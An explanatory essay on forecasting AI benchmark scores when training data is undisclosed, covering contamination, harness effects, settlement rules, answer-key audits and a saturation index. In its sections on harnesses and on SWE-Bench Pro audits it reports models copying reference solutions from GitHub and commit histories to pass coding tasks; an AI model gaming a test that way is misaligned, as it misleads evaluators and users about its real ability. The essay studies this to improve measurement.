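# Forecasting AI benchmark scores when training data is undisclosed

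## Benchmark scores and what outsiders know about the models behind them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Successive models attempt the same tasks, so their scores form a series over time, and people who want to know how fast AI is advancing often extend that series into the future. This is much like trend forecasting in other fields, except that the developers of the leading models rarely disclose their training data, so the forecaster does not know how the past scores came about.

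In early 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast the frontier score on SWE-bench Verified for January 2026. The frontier score is the best score any model has reached on a benchmark by a given date. SWE-bench Verified is a coding benchmark of 500 real faults reported in public software projects. The model receives the project's code as it stood at the time and has to repair the fault, and a repair counts if it passes automatic tests that the model does not see. Pimpale and colleagues predicted that AI systems would solve 54% of the problems with simple tools and 87% with the best tools anyone had built for them.

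The models learn in two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token, or word fragment, across a very large body of text. In post-training, the developer trains it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material, such as worked examples, human ratings of its answers, and exercises that a program can mark. Training data means everything the model learns from in either stage. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, and model size is the number of parameters, or adjustable values, in the model. Forecasters would like to know all of these, but compute matters most for extrapolation, since earlier work found that performance rises roughly in step with the logarithm of compute.

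### Five ways a score can rise

Suppose the frontier score on a coding benchmark rises from 60% to 72% in six months. Five things could have caused the increase, alone or together.

The obvious one is greater ability: the newer model is simply better at repairing software, including software it has never met.

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It can happen without anyone intending it, because people discuss public test questions on forums and copy them into other datasets, which developers' web crawlers then collect. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, report that every major language model they had tested had extensive, detailed knowledge of the contents of standard test datasets from Kaggle, the competition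 platform where most of these researchers work. They mention this in passing and give no measurements. They also point out that a model that does well on a professional exam may have gained expertise or may have met sample papers in training, and that it is hard to tell which.

A developer can train a model on the test task by generating many thousands of new bug-repair exercises in the benchmark's format, without copying any of the 500 originals. The model then gets better at such repairs, and possibly much better at them than at other programming. Some of that gain is real skill, so this practice is harder to judge than contamination.

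Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort that goes into prompts, tools and computation to get the best score out of a given model. Pimpale and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified through a deliberately simple harness (the software, tools and budgets through which a model takes a test). It consisted of two command shells and a file editor, with a limit of 50 messages and two million tokens per run, and the model scored around 33%. The same model scored 62.2% with the best public harness known to use it, a difference of about 29 points that its training can't explain.

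Finally, someone may change the test or its scoring. Suppose 50 of 500 questions have faulty answer keys, so correct answers to them don't count, and a model gets 360 of the other 450 right. Its score is 72%. If the maintainers remove the faulty questions, its score rises to 80% with the same answers.

An outsider who sees only the score has one equation with five unknowns:

12 points = ability + contamination + training on the test task + elicitation + changes to the test

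Any split that adds up to twelve fits the observation equally well, and in practice the terms also interact, since a better harness may help a stronger model more. Maintainers usually announce revisions to a test, and an independent evaluator can hold the harness constant, as Pimpale and colleagues did when they ran 17 models through their own. Ability, contamination and training on the test task are harder to separate, because all three arise during training, where outsiders can't see them, and all three produce more correct answers. There are indirect tests for leaked questions, but the direct way to separate the three would be to look at the training data, or at least a good description of it.

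### What developers disclose

The broadest survey of disclosure is an annual scorecard. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each covering whether the company publishes a particular piece of information about its flagship model. The average was 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, but the two averages are not closely comparable because the team replaced or rewrote most of the indicators and made several of them stricter (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). The individual indicators are more useful to a forecaster than the total.

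Eight of the 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Amazon and xAI, disclosed none of the basic properties of their training data, such as its amount or its mix of languages and subjects. Only IBM and the business-software company Writer gave a figure for the compute used in the final training run. Wan and colleagues add that the models with the highest outside estimates of compute come from the developers who disclose least about it. OpenAI, Google, Amazon and xAI also scored zero for information about the model itself, a category that includes its size and architecture.

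One indicator bears directly on contamination, namely whether the developer measures and discloses the overlap between its training data and the tests on which it reports scores. None of the 13 companies earned the point. Twelve of them published scores for their models' capabilities, so outsiders have the results without the overlap figures they would most need to interpret them. Two further indicators relate to other sources of a score rise. Seven companies listed the capabilities they had optimised for in post-training, which is only a hint of training on the test task. Two companies, AI21 Labs and IBM, released the code and prompts that would let others repeat their evaluations.

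These grades describe models from the first half of 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5. For newer models, the best evidence comes from the European Union, where Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of the model's training content. This requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, its AI Office has been able to enforce the requirement since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

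Providers disclose fairly little in a summary. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), a provider names the large public datasets it used, describes its other sources in general terms, and lists the internet domains that make up the top 10% of its scraped data by volume. The summary covers both pre-training and post-training. The provider reports the quantity of data by choosing one of three very broad ranges. Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, compared early filings and found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a small open model with three billion parameters all fell in the top range for text, "more than 10 trillion tokens". A forecaster therefore could not use that field to tell a frontier system from a model that runs on a laptop. Maynard also points out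 that no outside party audits the entries.

Compliance started slowly but has since improved a good deal. In December 2025, four months after the duty began, Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that OpenAI and Google had released GPT-5 and Gemini 3 with only very brief descriptions of their training data. AIAL, a research group in Dublin, now lists 80 summaries in its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, including those for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The group grades summaries from A+ to F. It gives the GPT-6 Astra summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and the Fable 5.1 summary a C and a D+. It also lists 46 models that, according to its preliminary analysis, need a summary and appear to lack one, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6.

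Even a perfect summary would almost certainly not show that a given test question was in the data. A file of 500 questions is far too small to count as a large dataset. The list of scraped sites gives only domain names, so an entry for a code-hosting site does not show which of its millions of pages the crawler took. For synthetic data, meaning text generated by another AI model, the provider mostly just names that model. The Commission states that the template does not require details of specific works, and that the AI Office will not check whether particular content went into training. The most useful field for a forecaster may be the date the provider stopped acquiring data, because a question written after that date cannot be in that data.

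Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training datasets on their own websites. The summary must include the datasets' sources or owners, the number of data points (a general range will do), the collection period, and whether the developer used synthetic data. The summary describes whole datasets, so a developer could comply fully without revealing whether a particular test item was in the training data.

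Even when a model has open weights, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, outsiders usually can't tell what it was trained on. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the recipe for its training data. Some other models do come with their data, such as a fully open Swiss public model, and outsiders can search that data for a test question. But the top four models in the ranking that Mozilla reproduces are closed, and the top models set frontier scores.

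Pimpale and colleagues extrapolated from release dates alone to predict SWE-bench Verified scores, because training compute was no longer public for most frontier models. Release date is a proxy for everything that changed from one model to the next.

### The score and the ability behind it

A forecaster can predict either the score a benchmark will show on a certain day or the ability that score is meant to measure. For SWE-bench Verified, that ability is roughly the share of new bugs in comparable software that a model could fix. A forecaster can be right about one and wrong about the other.

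In a hypothetical case, a forecaster predicts that the top score on a 500-question benchmark will reach 80% in a year, and that the best model will then also solve about 80% of fresh problems of the same kind. A year later, the best model gets exactly 400 questions right, as predicted. Unknown to anyone outside the company, 150 of the questions were in its training data, and it answered all of those correctly. It got 250 of the remaining 350 right, or 71%. If the leaked questions were no easier than the others, the model will solve about 71% of fresh problems, nine points below the forecast. If 300 questions had leaked and the model had answered them all correctly, the same 80% score would mean it got only 100 of the other 200 right, or 50%.

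The error can also run the other way. Someone who correctly predicted exactly how capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be, but assumed a plain harness, would have forecast a frontier score of about 33%, while the score on a leaderboard was 62.2%.

Whether to forecast the published score or the model's underlying ability depends on the forecast's purpose. If a prediction market pays out on the published score, the forecaster can leave the effects of contamination and training on the test task in the trend, as long as there is reason to think they will continue at a similar pace. A company deciding whether to hand its software maintenance to a model needs to know the model's ability, so it should treat both effects as errors and remove them.

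The gap widens when people treat a benchmark as a sign of general competence. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a single year, while a top model read an analog clock correctly only 50.1% of the time. This suggests that a correct forecast of the coding scores would have been a poor guide to what models could do on other tasks. It is not evidence against the coding scores themselves, since reading clocks has little to do with repairing code.

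### The S-shaped curve and the logit

Scores have a floor and a ceiling, and this governs the shape of their growth. While a benchmark is far too hard, models improve without solving much of it. Then they come within reach of the bulk of the questions and the score climbs quickly, and at the end only the hardest questions remain and the climb slows down. Plotted over time, the result tends to look like a stretched letter S. The usual formula for it, and the one Pimpale and colleagues fitted, is

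p = 1 / (1 + e^−(ax + b))

where p is the score as a fraction between 0 and 1, x is whatever the forecaster extrapolates from (a date, for instance), and a and b are numbers chosen to fit the past scores.

Curves are awkward to extend by eye or by simple regression. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1−p)). Applying it to both sides of the formula turns the curve into a straight line, ax + b.

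| Score | Odds, p/(1−p) | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 80% | 4 | +1.39 |

On the logit scale, going from 20% to 50% and going from 50% to 80% are equal steps of 1.39, and each multiplies the odds by four. If each step took a year, a straight line through the raw scores would give an impossible 110% for the year after. A straight line through the logits would give 2.77, or 94%, and then 98.5% a year later. The logit projection assumes that 100% is attainable, which is not true for many benchmarks.

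In the example, the yearly gain shrinks from 30 points to 14 and then to about 4, although the logit rises at the same rate throughout. A flattening score therefore doesn't by itself mean that ability has stopped growing. However, the logit transformation magnifies small differences near the top of the scale. Moving from 98% to 99% adds as much to the logit as moving from 50% to 67%. On a benchmark of 500 questions, that one point is five questions, so five leaked or faulty questions are enough to distort the trend.

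## Choosing the score series and the rule that settles the forecast

Before fitting a curve, a forecaster has to decide which scores to use. The same model can get different scores on the same benchmark, depending on which questions evaluators use, how many attempts they allow and what they accept as success. The forecaster has to specify the same choices in the settlement rule, the written statement of which published score will decide whether the forecast was right. If the settlement rule uses different choices from the past scores, the forecast can miss by tens of points even if the trend continues as expected.

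### Questions, attempts and credit

SWE-Bench Pro is a coding benchmark that its makers designed as a successor to SWE-bench Verified. Its public part had 731 tasks until October 2026, when *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or dropped defective tasks, leaving 642. The revision also defined a Hard split of 51 tasks. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 94.9% on the full set and 58.8% on the Hard split, a drop of 36 points. Claude Opus 5 drops only 1.4 points, from 99.4% to 98.0%. Because the drop differs by model, a forecaster can't convert full-set scores into Hard-split scores by subtracting a constant.

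The number of attempts allowed per task also affects the score. *SoftwareGym* (2026) reports three runs of the model Seed 2.1 Pro on 244 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which the model operates a desktop computer. The runs scored 72.6%, 70.1% and 68.5%, an average of 70.4%. If a task counts as solved when any of the three attempts succeeds, the score is 79.5%. If all tasks were equally hard and the attempts were independent, three attempts would give 1 − 0.296³, or about 97%. The actual gain is much smaller, presumably because the model tends to fail the same tasks each time. The score for several attempts therefore can't be calculated from the score for one.

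Then there is partial credit. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder successor to OSWorld, with 108 workflows that take a person about 1.6 hours each at the median. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average. If s is the fraction of credit a model earns on a task and N is the number of tasks, the two published scores are

partial score = 100 × (sum of all s) / N

full-completion score = 100 × (number of tasks with s = 1) / N

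A model that got nine tenths of the way through every task would score 90% on partial credit and zero on full completion. In the benchmark's original results, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54.8% on partial credit and fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. The choice of formula can also reverse a ranking. GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 on partial credit (49.5% to 48.9%) but well behind on full completion (13.0% to 18.2%).

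The rule also needs to specify the denominator. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes an extreme case from a cybersecurity benchmark of 1,000 questions. The scoring program could read only two of Gemma-4's answers, and both were correct. The benchmark's code divides by the number of readable answers and reports 100%, whereas dividing by the total number of questions gives 0.2%.

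### Tools, budgets and harnesses

A model with internet access can look up a benchmark's answers. While repairing SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved only 237 of those tasks. The 114 lost tasks equal almost 16 percentage points on the 731-task test.

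The largest recent harness effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small, unfamiliar games that a model has to explore without instructions. The score compares the number of actions the model needs with the number people need. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for one model under two harnesses, at every level of reasoning effort (a setting for how much the model may think before it acts):

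| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

ARC Prize, which maintains the benchmark, published the best figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, together in September 2026. Its Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the record when it grows long. The reasoning budget greatly affects scores under the Standard harness but barely affects them under the Provider Adapter. Under the Standard harness, the model did better with no reasoning than with a little.

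OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how the official harness can lower a model's score. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game afresh at each move. When OpenAI changed both settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize's own runs of GPT-6 Astra later showed a wider gap between the two setups. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize had replied to OpenAI that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. It now publishes both scores with labels. Both positions seem reasonable to me as answers to different questions, and a forecaster has to choose which score to predict.

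OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave only the 99.9% score in its opening summary. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets, including TNW, then compared that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. When both models use the same harness, the rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%, or 3.0 logits. Mixing harnesses makes it 7.8% to 99.9%, or 9.4 logits, so a trend line through that pair would be about three times too steep.

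Most harness effects are smaller than this. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three widely used coding harnesses and repeated many runs unchanged to measure how much scores vary by chance. On the larger of their two sets of SWE-bench Verified tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons. But OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with one model, and it led one of them by 14 points with another model on the 45 hardest tasks. Liu and Han also cite an experiment in which ten identical runs on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points, so many published harness gains could be noise.

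Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same benchmark, however, differed by 29 points between a simple harness and the best public one, probably because those two harnesses differed in kind. Pimpale and colleagues note that the best public harnesses typically use more computation on each problem and often build in knowledge of the benchmark, such as separate prompts for locating the bug, writing tests and trying again. Their own harness did none of this. Liu and Han, by contrast, compared three general-purpose products. Large gaps seem to arise when a harness leaves out something the model relies on, such as its memory, or adds help designed for the test.

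A forecaster can hold the harness constant, which gives a cleaner record of model progress, or take the best result under any harness, which is closer to what the public sees. The best-result series also includes progress in harness design, so it can jump when someone finds a better setup for an existing model.

### Who ran the test, and when

Developers and outside evaluators sometimes get different scores for the same model. *GardenBench* (2026) cites a case from 2023, in which Google's paper on Gemini reported 71.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, while outside researchers reported 65.2%. Such gaps do not appear to be typical. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared developers' scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with those from its own runs and found no statistically significant difference for any of the top models it tested. Evaluators have fewer decisions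 to make when running multiple-choice tests than when running long computer tasks, so the agreement may not carry over to OSWorld or SWE-Bench Pro.

A forecaster also has to decide whether a model counts before the public can use it. Developers can announce scores for internal models months ahead of release, or for models they never release. The forecaster must also choose which dates to use, because a developer may release a model in December and an evaluator may not test it until February. Release dates suit the trend, since they show when the model became available. For the settlement rule, the date a score is published works better, because the question can't be settled before then.

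### Building the frontier series

The frontier series keeps a model only if no earlier model scored higher. Here is a hypothetical year on one benchmark:

| Release | Model | Score | In the frontier series? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | A | 40% | yes |
| March | B | 36% | no |
| May | C | 52% | yes |
| August | D | 61% | yes |
| November | E | 58% | no |

The frontier rises 21 points in the seven months from January to August, or 3 points a month. If nobody publishes a score for model D, model E takes its place, and the frontier rises 18 points in ten months, or 1.8 points a month. Missing high scores therefore make progress look slower and later than it was. If model B's score is missing instead, the frontier doesn't change. Hiding poor results doesn't distort a frontier series, although it would distort an average over all models.

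High scores are missing mostly when developers lose interest in a benchmark. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) found no reported scores on MMLU or MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, for any of the four frontier models it surveyed. The best score it found on each belonged to Sarvam-105B, an Indian model that trailed GPT-5.6 Sol by about 15 points on GPQA Diamond. A frontier series built from those reports would put a weaker model at the top. Agarwal and Jain also warn that "not reported" may mean the developer never ran the test, kept the result private, or considered it irrelevant, and the public record doesn't show which.

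Independent evaluators drop tests too. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page for a widely quoted index of AI models, lists 14 "legacy" evaluations, including GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. The index has reached version 5.0, so a forecast of its score needs to specify the version.

### Taking the best of many attempts

The highest score rises with the number of attempts even if the models don't improve. Suppose each run of a model has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, roughly the size in the rerun experiment that Liu and Han cite. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the best of five runs will average 1.7 points above the model's true mean, the best of ten 2.3 points and the best of fifty 3.4 points. A frontier series that includes more and more models, harnesses and runs therefore drifts up by a few points from luck alone.

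The main evidence that developers exploit this comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The votes produce a rating for each model, and a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of the votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants there before releasing Llama 4, and that providers could publish the one they preferred and withhold the rest. The paper also simulates the advantage this gives but reports it inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another.

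They also tested this with real models. Two identical copies of one model received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097. The margins of error were around 20 points either way. The gap between the identical copies is well within them, so it shows only how much ratings can vary by chance.

LMArena, which runs the site, disputed the size of the effect. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulated gain depends entirely on how much variation Singh and colleagues assumed between variants, and that picking a better variant differs from picking a lucky one. This is a fair point, and it probably refutes the 100-point figure. It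 doesn't address the programmer Simon Willison's complaint that the public never sees the scores of the variants a company discards.

Most benchmarks also lack LMArena's stream of new votes, which gradually corrects a lucky score. On a fixed test, a lucky score stays in the record unless somebody runs the model again.

Evidence from other benchmarks is mixed. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, and found that most reported scores were higher than the same model's median score across a range of plausible prompts. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models' estimated capabilities on benchmarks that frontier developers report with those on benchmarks they don't, and found no statistically significant sign of selective reporting or of optimising for the test. That comparison is rather crude,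 because it counted a benchmark as reported if a single frontier developer had publicly reported it once. Selection seems to change scores by a few points in most cases, and a change of harness can change them by far more.

### A complete question and its settlement rule

Suppose that in July 2026, shortly after OSWorld 2.0 appeared, a forecaster wanted to ask, "Will an AI model fully complete at least 50% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0 by 30 June 2027?" A workable settlement rule might read as follows.

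- The test is all 108 tasks in the release of 24 June 2026. Subsets and later releases do not count.
- The score is the percentage of tasks on which the model earns full credit, with one attempt per task. If the evaluator ran the whole test several times, the average decides. A task that fails to start counts as zero.
- The model may take up to 500 steps per task, under any harness and at any reasoning effort. It may use the tools the benchmark provides but may not look up solutions to the tasks, and no person may help it.
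- The evaluator must be XLANG Lab, which leads the benchmark, or another organisation that did not develop the model and publishes its settings.
- The public must be able to use the model, free or for payment, by 30 June 2027.
- The evaluator must publish the score by the same date. Corrections published before 31 July 2027 count.
- If no evaluator publishes a qualifying score for any model released after the question opened, the question is void.

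Several of these clauses soon applied. The maintainers issued another release on 8 August, and *RSIAgent* (2026) used it to report results on an 82-task subset that runs offline. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reported 21.2% full completion for its largest model, just above Claude Opus 4.8's 20.6%. Under the rule, that score doesn't count until an outside evaluator reproduces it.

Suppose the question didn't mention full credit and was only whether a model will "score at least 50% on OSWorld 2.0". Claude Opus 4.8 already had a partial score of 54.8%, so if partial scores count, the answer was yes before the question opened. If full credit is required, the best model was less than halfway to 50%. Two forecasters with identical views about the coming year could answer 100% and 20%, and nothing that happened during the year would show who was the better forecaster.

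A forecasting question can become ambiguous after it is written. In August 2026, "Will any model reach 90% on ARC-AGI-3 this year?" looked clear enough, because ARC Prize's official scores all came from one standard setup. A month later, ARC Prize published scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model. The rule could have covered this by stating that if the publisher introduces a new way of running or scoring the test, the question will be settled using the method in use when it opened.

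## Estimating the highest reachable score and testing for saturation

On many benchmarks, even a perfect model would score below 100%, because some answer keys contain errors, some questions omit information needed to answer them, and some grading programs reject correct answers. The highest score a benchmark allows in practice is its ceiling. A forecaster who sets the ceiling too high will mistake scores leveling off near the true ceiling for a slowdown in AI.

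### Adjusting for guessing and for faulty questions

Scores can also have a floor above zero, since random guessing on a four-option test earns about 25%. Call the observed score s, the guessing score g and the ceiling c. The share of the usable range that a model has covered is

p = (s − g) / (c − g)

and its logit is ln((s − g)/(c − s)). Epoch AI rescales scores in this way before using them in its capability index, which estimates one number per model from its scores on many benchmarks. On a four-option test with 5% wrong keys, g is 25% and c is 95%. A score of 80% becomes 79%, so little changes, but a score of 40% becomes 21%.

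The guessing score is easy to work out, but the ceiling takes more effort. Suppose an audit finds that a share e of the questions is faulty, and that models get credit for a share q of those anyway. Then

c = 1 − e(1 − q)

On a mathematics test with numerical answers, q should be close to zero, because a model would have to arrive at the same wrong number as the answer key. On a coding test, q can be much larger.

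### What two audits found

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. Tiers 1 to 3 run from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research mathematics. In an early check, Epoch AI, which maintains the benchmark, arranged second reviews of a random sample and found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released the corrected version on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the team repaired 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the original 350 in total.

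The early reviewers must have missed most of the errors, because bad luck in sampling can't explain the gap between 5% and 42%. If 42% of questions are faulty, a random sample of 20 will contain at most one faulty question only about 3 times in 10,000. When the true error rate is e and reviewers spot a share d of the faulty questions, an audit will report an error rate of e × d. Here d would be only about 12%. Taking the early check at face value would have put the ceiling at 95% when it was closer to 58%. Auditors can estimate d by slipping questions with known faults into the sample.

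For its index, Epoch AI assumes error rates of 43% for the old Tiers 1 to 3 and 40% for the old Tier 4, which gives ceilings of 57% and 60%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1 to 3, which is 88% of the 57% ceiling. This rescaling is approximate because it assumes that no model got credit for a faulty problem. Where a model has taken both the old and new versions, Epoch uses only the new score. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch's posts, the correction raised scores across the board and left rankings broadly similar.

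OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February, when it gave up on the benchmark's predecessor in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), but it has now withdrawn that recommendation.

An automatic filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspect. OpenAI then reviewed those tasks in two separate ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task with access to the project's code, and a researcher made the final judgement, identifying 200 broken tasks (27.4% of all 731). In the other, five experienced software engineers examined each task and identified 249 (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks that had passed the filter, so both counts may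 be too low.

Most of the faults make tasks harder than they should be. Some tests require details that the prompt doesn't mention, and some prompts omit requirements or steer the model towards the wrong behaviour. But other tests check too little, so an incomplete fix passes. The engineers judged such lenient tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agent review put the figure at 4.1%.

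The best score OpenAI cites is 80.3%, or about 587 tasks, which is higher than the ceiling would be if every broken task were impossible (72.6% by the agents' count and 65.9% by the engineers'). To reach that score, even a model that solved every sound task would also have to pass at least 56 of the 200 tasks the agents counted as broken, or 105 of the 249 the engineers counted. Lenient tests could account for 30 of those passes by the agents' count or 69 by the engineers', which still leaves roughly 26 or 36 to explain.

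Some models probably copied the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' commit histories, the logs of past changes. A model may also pass a flawed task by guessing an unstated requirement, or the reviewers may have been too strict. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit of the whole set in which 15% to 24% of the tasks were judged unsolvable. That implies a ceiling between 76% and 85%, which fits the 80.3% score better. Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% on the set that Dan and colleagues repaired, so few impossible tasks can remain there.

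A score above the estimated ceiling means that either the audit overstated the faults or models are getting credit for work they didn't do.

### Counting the questions that any model has solved

Audits need experts. It is easier to count the questions that at least one model has solved in at least one run. Unless the model made a lucky guess or had seen a leaked answer, each of these questions must be solvable, so the highest reachable score is at least their share of the benchmark.

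Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* applies this method to the old FrontierMath. Epoch pooled its assorted existing runs, calling the result "pass@the-kitchen-sink", and estimated that the share of problems solved would probably level off below 70%. As a check, Epoch gave GPT-5 100 more attempts at each of ten problems it had never solved in its earlier runs. It solved none of them. Ten problems is a small sample, though. If GPT-5 could solve a quarter of the unsolved problems, a draw of ten would still miss all of those about 6% of the time.

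The later audit suggests that many of the remaining problems were impossible for any model, though the obvious conclusion at the time was that they were too hard for existing models. The count alone doesn't show whether a question is hard or broken.

Estimating the highest reachable score from repeated runs is also nearly useless while a benchmark is still far too hard. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on the 48 private Tier 4 problems. Each run solved six problems and together they solved eight, so four were solved in both runs. A formula ecologists use to estimate an animal population from two catches gives 6 × 6 / 4 = 9 problems within the model's reach, or 19%. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the formula assumes that all nine are equally easy to solve. The highest reachable score was about 60%, but the estimate describes what GPT-5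 Pro could do. It would approach 60% only once strong models had tried every problem many times and newer models had stopped adding solutions.

### The saturation index

A benchmark is saturated when its best models score near the ceiling and the differences between their scores are no longer statistically significant. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) proposes an index between 0 and 1 that measures how close the top models' scores are. The index is calculated from the best score s₁, the fifth-best score s₅ and the number of questions n.

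The first step is to replace n with a smaller effective size, n_eff = n^α, where α is normally 0.5. The standard error of the gap between the two scores is then

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n_eff]

Dividing the gap by this error gives the normalised range, R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE, and the index is exp(−R²). Akhtar and colleagues label index values below 0.01 "very low", those from 0.01 to 0.3 "low", from 0.3 to 0.7 "moderate", from 0.7 to 0.9 "high", and 0.9 or more "very high".

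Take a benchmark of 500 questions with a top score of 95% and a fifth-best score of 92%. With α = 0.5, n_eff is √500, or 22.4. The sum of the two variance terms is 0.0475 + 0.0736 = 0.1211, so the standard error is √(0.1211/22.4) = 0.0736. The gap of 0.03 gives R = 0.41, and the index is exp(−0.166) = 0.85. Other values of α give very different answers:

| α | Effective number of questions | Standard error of the gap | R | Index | Label |
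|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 34.8 points | 0.09 | 0.99 | very high |
| 0.5 | 22.4 | 7.4 points | 0.41 | 0.85 | high |
| 1 | 500 | 1.6 points | 1.93 | 0.02 | low |

Ordinary sampling theory corresponds to α = 1. Akhtar and colleagues chose 0.5 because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with α = 1 the largest ones would get tiny standard errors and very low index values. They also tested how much their settings matter across all the benchmarks they studied:

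| Settings compared | Rank correlation | Benchmarks that keep the same label |
|---|---|---|
| top three models against top five | 0.92 | 48.3% |
| α = 0 against α = 0.5 | 0.88 | 23.3% |
| α = 1 against α = 0.5 | 0.92 | 18.3% |

Only 11 of 60 benchmarks keep their label when α goes from 0.5 to 1, though most of the changes are to a neighbouring label and the order of the benchmarks is fairly stable. The index therefore works well for ranking benchmarks by how tightly their top models cluster, but badly as a yes-or-no test of whether any one benchmark is saturated.

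Setting α = 1 would not solve the problem, because the index's labels don't suit that value. In the study's data, the top five scores on the 500 problems of MATH-500 ranged from 98.2% to 99.2%, which leaves almost no room for improvement. The index is 0.92 with α = 0.5, but only 0.14, or "low", with α = 1. Five identical models with independent random errors would on average show a gap of about 1.6 standard errors between first and fifth. With α = 1, that gap gives an index of about 0.07, which is also "low".

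A forecaster with access to the answers to individual questions can test for saturation more accurately than any version of the index, because the formula treats the two scores as independent even though the models answered the same questions. In the example, the first model got 475 right and the fifth got 460. Suppose they differed on only 25 questions, with the first model right on 20 and the fifth on 5. The standard error of the gap is then 1.0 point, so the 3-point gap is three standard errors. The benchmark still separates these two models clearly, although the published index would be 0.85.

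### Which benchmarks saturate

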